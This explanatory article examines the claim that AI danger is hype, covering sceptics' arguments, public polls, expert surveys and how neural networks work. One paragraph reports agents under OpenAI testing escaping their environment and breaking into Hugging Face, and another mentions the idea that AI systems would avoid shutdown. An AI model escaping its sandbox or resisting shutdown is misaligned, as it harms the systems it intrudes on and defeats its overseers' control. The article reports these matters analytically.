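# Is the danger of advanced AI hype? The argument that current methods have a ceiling, and the evidence on it

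## What do people mean when they call AI danger hype?

Some AI researchers, company executives and philosophers believe that advanced AI poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Others, including people who have spent their careers in the field, call that belief hype. They may mean that AI is much weaker than the people warning about it believe, or that those people have something to sell, and often they mean both.

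The science writer Philip Ball, in an October 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect, traces stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. The modern warning is more specific. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical re-examination, traces it to I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, and divides it into three steps. First, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which build better successors in turn (the intelligence explosion). Second, this leads to superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Third, that system's aims conflict with human survival (lethal misalignment). The dispute reached the front pages in September 2026, after the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned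 from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning.

### How developers build a language model

Most of the dispute is about large language models. These are neural networks that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude both run on these models.

A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. A large model has many billions of them, and before training they are random, so the output is gibberish.

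Training starts with an enormous quantity of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it predicted. Over *N* tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token that actually came at position *t*, *θ* stands for all the parameters together, and *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on it is about 0.69. At one in a hundred the loss is about 4.6, and at complete certainty it is zero. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction of change that would lower the loss. The training program moves every parameter a small step that way and goes on to the next batch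 of text. Nobody types in the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry. Whatever the finished model can do with either comes from parameter values that lowered the loss. Scaling means training with more parameters, more data or more computation while keeping the method broadly the same.

A model that has only been through this stage does little but continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of having the model imitate examples. For instance, the model generates many attempts at a programming problem. An automatic test marks the ones that run correctly, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more probable. An attempt can earn the reward even if no person ever wrote that solution, which bears on the claim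 that such a system can only repeat what it has read.

Two additions have changed how people use these models. The first is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use this text as scratch paper. The second is tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web or run a few lines of code, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The industry calls a model an agent when it runs in a loop like this, acting and then reading what happened.

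### The argument, step by step

The case for dismissing the danger turns up in columns, newsletters and conversation, and seldom in full. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Machine learning is established mathematics.
2. So its abilities have a ceiling near today's level.
3. The people who warn otherwise profit from the warning.
4. So there is no existential risk.

Step 2 is the ceiling claim that current machine-learning methods cannot become much more capable. Step 3, in the strong form that most people intend, is the marketing claim that companies warn of AI catastrophe because they profit from the warnings.

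Step 1 is a factual claim and is close enough to true. Prediction, loss and parameter updates all consist of arithmetic, probability and calculus that a mathematician of 1900 would have recognised. Step 2 is also a factual claim, but it is a forecast, and the "so" in front of it depends on an unstated premise that a system built from familiar operations cannot do much more than such systems already do. Step 3 is a claim about motives. Step 4 is again a factual claim, and a far larger one than the first three.

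Some writers move quickly from the first step to the last. In TyN Magazine's *Drink the Kool-Aid all you want*, a columnist describes language models as systems that predict words statistically, infers that they cannot think or rival human cognition, and concludes that AI is no more an existential threat than computer code is. The columnist limits the premise to the present by calling the models "at least for now, just mathematical models", but does not limit the conclusion in the same way.

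Even if current methods do have a ceiling, that alone would not establish step 4. The argument must also assume that AI with abilities at or near today's level is too weak to cause an existential catastrophe, whoever uses it, and that nobody will replace current methods with better ones. The TyN columnist addresses human use of AI with an analogy. Designers of the thermonuclear bomb depended on a new kind of computer, one of which ran a single calculation for sixty days, but the weapon of mass destruction was the bomb, not the computer. This establishes which of the two was the weapon, but it isn't reassuring about the computer's role, because by the columnist's own account nobody would have invented the bomb without it.

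The marketing claim, which is about motives, does not directly support step 4. A roofer profits from telling a householder that the roof is about to leak, but the roof may still leak. The claim is more useful as an answer to an obvious objection: if the methods are close to their limit, why do so many people who work with them say the opposite? The sceptic can reply that they profit from saying so, and that their testimony should therefore count for little. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it is coherent, but its conclusion depends entirely on the ceiling claim and the unstated assumptions that go with it. Evidence of a profit motive cannot rescue the conclusion if the ceiling claim is false, and there could be a ceiling even without such a motive.

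Two pieces from September 2026 combine the steps in roughly this way. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that a language model cannot decide to wipe out humanity, because it has no mind, no memory, no ability to reason and no model of the world, and that talk of doom inflates the claims of the companies selling AI. The point about memory is half right. Ordinary use leaves a model's parameters unchanged, but an agent can write notes to a file and read them back the next day. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* is ruder ("Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity") and says less about the technology and more about motives. It observes that insiders who predict doom mostly keep their jobs, and argues that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and debate only how to manage it. Marketing, vanity and sincere belief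 may all play a part. The column allows for sincere belief, and concedes outright that the people who are alarmed might be right. It proposes smashing the machines, a harsher policy than most people who fear extinction propose.

### Four sorts of sceptic

The word "sceptic" covers people who reject different steps and would change their minds for different reasons.

Some people who call AI danger hype doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to threaten humanity's existence. In *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, Briggs puts the chance of an existential threat at "none" because he thinks computer models are inherently limited. He argues that a computer is a collection of switches, and that one that ticks billions of times a second is no more alive than one that ticks once a day. He also denies that models learn. He compares fitting a model to data to filling cups of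 various sizes with water, which no one thinks teaches a cup how much it holds. Even if Briggs is right about life and minds, that would not establish his conclusion, because speed makes an enormous difference to what a machine can do. He does accept that bad people can use computer models for evil.

Others accept that AI is very capable but doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. Jerry Kaplan, who took a doctorate in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, told Claire Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the story of machines rising up to eliminate humanity is complete nonsense. In the same answer, he said the technology is very powerful and its near-term risks deserve public attention. He was more careful with Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, where he would not rule out extinction but compared its likelihood to that of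 aliens landing tomorrow. Mounk introduced him as someone who has argued that something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the range of mental work, may already exist. None of this relies on a claim that current methods have a ceiling. Kaplan also takes existential risk to mean only human extinction, so his answer doesn't address the other permanent losses that the term covers.

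Kaplan's view of the Hugging Face incident is an example of this position. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan does not dispute the break-in. He told Mounk that OpenAI had switched off its own safety controls and that this was reasonable in a test, much as an engineer might cut a car's brake line to see what happens. The thousand agents in the headlines were one program running many times in parallel. He sees the escape as a failure of the test environment and blames incompetence and negligence at OpenAI. This explains well who was responsible, but it is less reassuring about the next mistake, when equally careless people may be testing a more capable system.

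The psychologist Steven Pinker has reached a view close to Kaplan's by a different route. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He still thinks the extinction risk is exaggerated, and worries instead about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes Pinker's main objection, that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an omniscient machine. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is, in any ordinary sense, more intelligent than GPT-3,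 and that later versions will improve further and at some point surpass humans. This answers the point about intelligence fairly well, but not the point about knowledge, because a clever machine may still have to wait for the results of an experiment.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, doubts that AI will cause human extinction. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls such forecasts "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He and his colleagues had examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate alteration of the climate. All three required human action, and anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles. The RAND team nonetheless wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled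 out". If the assumptions are untestable, that weakens confident forecasts of safety as much as those of extinction.

A third group thinks the whole subject distracts from present harm. In Prospect, Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and holds that people who build regulation around a future fantasy lose sight of where the real power lies and neglect the hard work of governing the technology they already have. The commentary in the Los Angeles Times makes the same complaint and names environmental damage from data centres and lost jobs. This claim about priorities could be correct even if the existential risk were real. It depends on whether legislators who take up extinction then do less or more about fraud and privacy, which one could check.

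Finally, some people think the industry imposed the story of AI danger on everyone else. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx says the motive is money in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Ball holds a subtler version of this view.

### Where Ball and Marcus part

Ball complains in Prospect that journalists and politicians let the AI industry set the terms of debate. He says the companies could draw on two centuries of stories about intelligent machines, and that they cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations lie beyond ordinary understanding. Interviewers now react with awe when an insider estimates the odds of extinction, and they put critics in what Ball calls the "sceptics box". He thinks those who promise utopia and those who predict doom are closer than most people believe, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. He considers artificial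 general intelligence, the industry's stated goal, scientifically meaningless. To him it is a loose collection of the abilities that happen to be technically feasible and commercially useful. He says his counter-argument is about how the debate is framed, not about the probabilities.

This is weaker than the claim that the warnings are marketing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, a column published about three weeks before the essay, Ball (2026) denies that the warnings are purely cynical and accepts that Coxon is really worried. In Prospect he adds that the companies now seem to believe their own myth. He also takes a long list of dangers seriously, from job losses and the theft of creative work to, at the extreme, help with biological weapons, though he thinks the last could be hard to carry out.

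Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of language models. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that superintelligence does not exist yet but presumably will, although readers often assume he thinks AI is too weak to be dangerous. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, now or any time soon. Even if superintelligent machines were trying to, he argues, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he finds it weakest on this point. He thinks people who warn of extinction underrate humanity and know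 nothing about how wars work.

The usual answer is that a chess player can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without being able to predict the opponent's winning moves. That is a fair reply to a demand for a detailed scenario. But chess players start with equal pieces, while humanity would start with the armies and the power stations, so the analogy doesn't answer Marcus's question about war.

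Marcus and Ball want different things from the other side. A detailed and credible account of how superintelligence could lead to extinction would answer Marcus's objection, but it would do little to satisfy Ball, who thinks the question already takes up too much of the conversation. Neither man endorses the four-step argument. Marcus expects machines to surpass people eventually, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting ceiling, and he believes the fear is sincere in at least some companies. He does think ten years of doom talk have made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time, but a sincere warning can have that effect as easily as a cynical one.

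Marcus is also worried about AI. On Fox Business in early October 2026, he predicted that it will cost human lives, and called the companies' self-regulation and the White House's safety framework insufficient (reported in Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

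## How many people doubt the danger, and do researchers agree with them?

In the United States, roughly one adult in four dismisses the danger. The most detailed figures come from an online poll of 2,064 people that the London firm Public First ran for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation. Its margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These shares add up to 63%, though headlines said two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. According to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news report, 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15%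 or so presumably didn't know.

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked about concern instead of risk. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The sceptical share was therefore 25%, compared with 22% in the other poll. Such close agreement between different questions is probably partly luck, because other wordings give very different results.

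### Distrust of the companies

Politico's pollsters also asked whether AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying. About half of the respondents said they do, while 26% said the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important. The published results don't show how many of that 26% also think the risk is small.

No pollster seems to have asked the public the plainer question of whether the warnings are exaggerated. The answers could well differ, since a person can think that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is sincere but overstates the danger, which is roughly Ball's view.

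Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded from the Politico poll that the public by and large believes what AI leaders are saying. The public may believe this one message, but most adults don't trust the leaders in general. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. If 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust these leaders, then at least 47% must be in both groups, because the two percentages add up to 147%.

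Distrust of AI companies is consistent with fear of AI, since someone who thinks a company is reckless has more reason to fear what it builds. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A sceptic therefore can't treat the public's distrust of the industry as doubt about the danger. Many people who distrust the companies want them under tighter control because they take the danger seriously. 86% of adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

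### Concern is not a probability

The longest series of answers comes from the polling firm YouGov, which asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents could take this to mean how worried they are, given how likely they think it is, or how much such an outcome would matter to them. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly answer "very concerned", because that is a high risk when everyone could die.

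Two polls from April 2023 show how much the choice of question affects the result. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 US adults, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned about extinction from AI. On 14 April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty, and that 72% worried little or not at all about AI. The first poll could be reported as "half of Americans fear extinction" and the second as "most Americans aren't worried" without anyone having changed their mind.

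Asking about likelihood isn't necessarily better. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% thought so of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God, and 25% of an alien invasion. They can't have been using "somewhat likely" as a forecaster would. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages, and AI ranked just ahead of a global inability to have children, at 36%, and an alien invasion.

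Some of the concern may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked in a separate survey about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned, at 43%.

The most reliable recent sample suggests less alarm than the 73% in Quinnipiac's headline. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. That is close to the 37% in the Politico poll who called the risk significant or thought extinction almost certain. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people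 unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing economic inequality (54%).

Whether a poll uses the word "concerned", "likely" or "high risk" can change the result by thirty points or more. A margin of error of two or three points doesn't include this effect, because it covers only chance differences in who was sampled.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. A sceptic could fairly say that these voters don't really believe their answer. But they may also think that extinction is far off, or that no candidate can do anything about it.

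Chapman University asks Americans every year what frightens them. In the 2026 survey, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt officials ranked first, as they do every year. Chapman collected the data in the spring, before the September warnings.

### News, party and experience

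The autumn polls followed an unusual run of bad news about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But answers to broader questions about AI hardly changed, which suggests that the headlines don't explain the fear. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, in a poll with a three-point margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with the 55% that Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported for March. Comparable polls about extinction from the weeks before and after the news are harder to find.

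Over a longer period, concern about extinction fell and then rose. YouGov (2023) found 46% of adults concerned in April 2023 and 43% when it repeated the question to 1,989 adults on 20 November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024 in which 36% were concerned. Language models improved a great deal over those twenty months, so concern did not rise with capability. The first poll came soon after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and the novelty may have worn off.

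The recovery since then has been politically lopsided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives' concern barely changed, even though President Donald Trump has called the warnings a "hoax".

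Other polls show a similar split. In the October Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The parties differ more on AI's risks in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious. But Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) noted that 17% of both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters chose the most pessimistic answer in Politico's poll, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

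Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people who know AI better fear it less, but they don't support the idea that fear of AI is just ignorance of it. In YouGov's comparison of extinction threats, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. The late-2024 survey found a similar pattern, with 49% concerned among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. But Chapman found in 2026 that heavy users worry less. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on answers from August, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, almost the same share as among all Americans, half of whom did. These surveys asked about different worries, and the people who used AI every week in early 2023 were an unusual group.

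### What people want done

In each poll, a majority or near-majority favours slowing or pausing AI development. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI is "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% said development should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from mid-September, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. It also found that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

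By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that he worried most about losing his job, and then brought up *Terminator*. Some people who think extinction is nonsense would still slow down a technology that threatens their wages, so support for a slowdown is a poor measure of how many people believe in existential risk.

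### Outside the United States

There is much less evidence elsewhere. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a University of Manchester review, covered 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. The United States was the subject of 28.3% of the studies, followed by Germany with 9.6% and the United Kingdom with 9.2%. Most studies asked about AI in general or about particular uses such as medicine and policing. The reviewers were surprised to find almost no questions about artificial general intelligence, which is central to the dispute about existential risk. Their search ended in March 2025, so it would have missed any later studies.

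British pollsters reacted to the events of September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a rise in concern there too. Views on AI are linked to politics in Britain as well as in America. NatCen (2025), a British social research institute, found that people with right-wing views were more inclined to see the benefits across a range of AI applications. But neither result measures how many people in Britain regard the extinction warnings as hype, and an American figure is a poor guide to opinion in India or Japan.

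### Do the warnings change minds?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the complaint, made by Stilgoe and others, that extinction stories distract from present harm. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate social effects or its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about various harms.

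The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and people in every group were far more worried about those harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simple version of the distraction claim, that people have a fixed capacity for worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators and newspaper editors, who have limited time and can't spend the same hours on superintelligence and facial recognition, however worried they are about both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage.

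A face-to-face event appears to be more persuasive. On 11 March 2026 Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and the organisers could match the two completed surveys for 89 of them.

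The main question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, 9 went up and none went down. Among the 10 who rated themselves experts, none went up and 2 went down.

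This audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title warns of everyone's death. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Nobody in the survey heard a sceptic speak instead, so the survey can't show whether Soares's arguments changed the newcomers' views or any confident speaker would have. Some people may also have given a higher number after an hour on the subject because they felt they ought to, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations. The two experts who lowered their numbers are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

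### What researchers think

The people who build and study AI are less alarmed than the Harvard audience, but most of them don't say the risk is zero. Their views matter because a sceptic could accept all of these polls and still attribute the public's alarm to films, whereas researchers should be better informed.

The largest clearly documented survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled them several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. At least half of them therefore answered 5% or less, while a smaller number gave answers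 high enough to raise the mean to about three times the median.

Whether an estimate of 5% agrees with the sceptics depends on what they are claiming. A researcher who gives that answer could honestly tick "very small" or "moderate" in the Politico poll, but not "none". They could even tick "significant", since few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

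Wording also affects the answers of people who use probability at work. Another group in the same survey gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. But losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Researchers apparently give a higher number when the question suggests a story. It would be unwise to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%, and both numbers measure opinion rather than the danger itself.

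About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Researchers who worry about extinction may have been more willing to answer a long survey on the future of AI, which would push the figures up. But people who think a technology may kill everyone are presumably less likely to make a career of building it, which would push the figures down. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The answers also date from autumn 2023 and concern models that are now several generations old.

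A different survey gives the ceiling claim more support. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* in March 2025, with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. On another question, 79% disagreed that public perceptions of AI's capabilities match reality. That second question is about as close as any expert survey comes to asking whether AI is hype, and most of the researchers said in effect that it was.

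That is still weaker than the ceiling claim, because current methods could improve a great deal without reaching general intelligence, and other methods might reach it. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, taken together, gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 if science continued without major disruption. A researcher can consistently accept those odds and doubt that current methods will reach general intelligence, and it seems likely that many do. AAAI's respondents were also volunteers, and anyone who has spent a career on an approach other than large neural networks has a professional reason to hope that scaling will fail. Sceptics suspect the companies of the same kind of motive, although the companies have more money at stake.

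### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

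Many of the experts Field surveyed didn't know the arguments for the danger. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown, because those aims help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. They might worry more if they read more, or they may have stopped reading about the subject because they found it unconvincing. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Field's sample is also small. But it does show that someone can be an expert on machine learning without having considered the case for existential risk, so experts who dismiss the risk don't always do so after weighing the arguments for it.

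For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides to try to resolve their disagreement through debate. The concerned group were experts on AI and its risks, and their median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and their median was 0.12%. The participants read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds.

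Neither side moved much towards the other. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of their disagreement, since each side could explain the other's position fairly well by the end. They expected that answering one of the best questions they found would narrow the twenty-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

But both groups in that study put the chance of AI surpassing humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics, who were the most careful the institute could find, therefore did not base their doubts on a ceiling. They differed from the other group in expecting slower change, more obstacles in the physical world, and people who would react in time. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a median chance of 30% and the other group 40% that AI would cause extinction,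 a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The 22 participants were hand-picked, so these numbers don't generalise.

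## Does being built from old mathematics limit what a system can do?

The mathematics in a language model is old. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the basics of probability in letters about gambling in 1654. By the 1670s Leibniz had the chain rule, which gives the overall effect of a change that passes through several steps. In 1847 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published gradient descent, which he wanted for astronomy. Training programs use it to adjust a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. In 1858 Arthur Cayley set out the rules of matrix multiplication, which combines a layer's inputs with its parameters.

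Other parts are recent. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. At each position in the text, a transformer calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. Engineers have since developed ways to train very large transformers without the process breaking down. The data and the hardware are newer still. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them for every token. A clerk who did one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 55,000 years to produce one token.

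The essay *AI and the doomsday scenario* (2026), which is sceptical about superintelligence, lists five basic ingredients of present AI: gradient descent, linear algebra with huge matrices, a parallel design based on neural networks, the contents of the internet, and vast computing power. Only the first two are old mathematics. Even if the sceptic is right that the mathematics is what matters, it doesn't follow that old operations can only produce a limited system, as a very small example shows.

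### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two switches that control the same staircase lamp work this way.

A single-layer network multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It can't compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so *t* can't be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the network outputs 1 for (1, 1), where the right answer is 0. No choice of weights and threshold works, so no amount of training data can help.

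Now add a layer. Let relu(*z*) equal *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, and take

$$f(x,y)=\mathrm{relu}(x+y)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x+y-1)$$

| *x*, *y* | relu(*x*+*y*) | relu(*x*+*y*−1) | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

All four answers are right. Kang's *Deep feedforward networks* teaches students the same solution with the same weights. The two relu terms form a hidden layer, a layer between the input and the output. It turns the four pairs of inputs into new pairs (the middle columns of the table) that a weighted sum can separate, which it couldn't do with the old ones. According to *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter from Adam Mickiewicz University, the fundamental principle of deep learning is that the right representation makes a hard problem easy.

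The gain comes from arranging multiplication, addition and a comparison with zero in the right order, rather than from relu itself. A single relu unit also fails: if it gives the right answers for the first three pairs, it gives at least 2 for the last. Relu isn't necessary either, because the thresholds of the 1960s are enough. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with many of the pioneers, shows a version in which a hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the total. Adding layers doesn't help without something like relu or a threshold between them. If you delete both relus from the formula above, it simplifies to 2 − *x* − *y*, which one layer could have computed.

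As the number of inputs grows, a single threshold unit can compute a smaller share of the possible yes-or-no functions. With two inputs, it can compute 14 of 16. With four, it can compute 1,882 of 65,536, or under 3%. Adding a hidden layer removes this restriction. For example, parity extends exclusive-or to any number of inputs by testing whether an odd number of them are on. A network can compute the parity of 100 inputs with 100 hidden units. The first unit switches on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit then alternately adds and subtracts their values.

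### The universal approximation theorem

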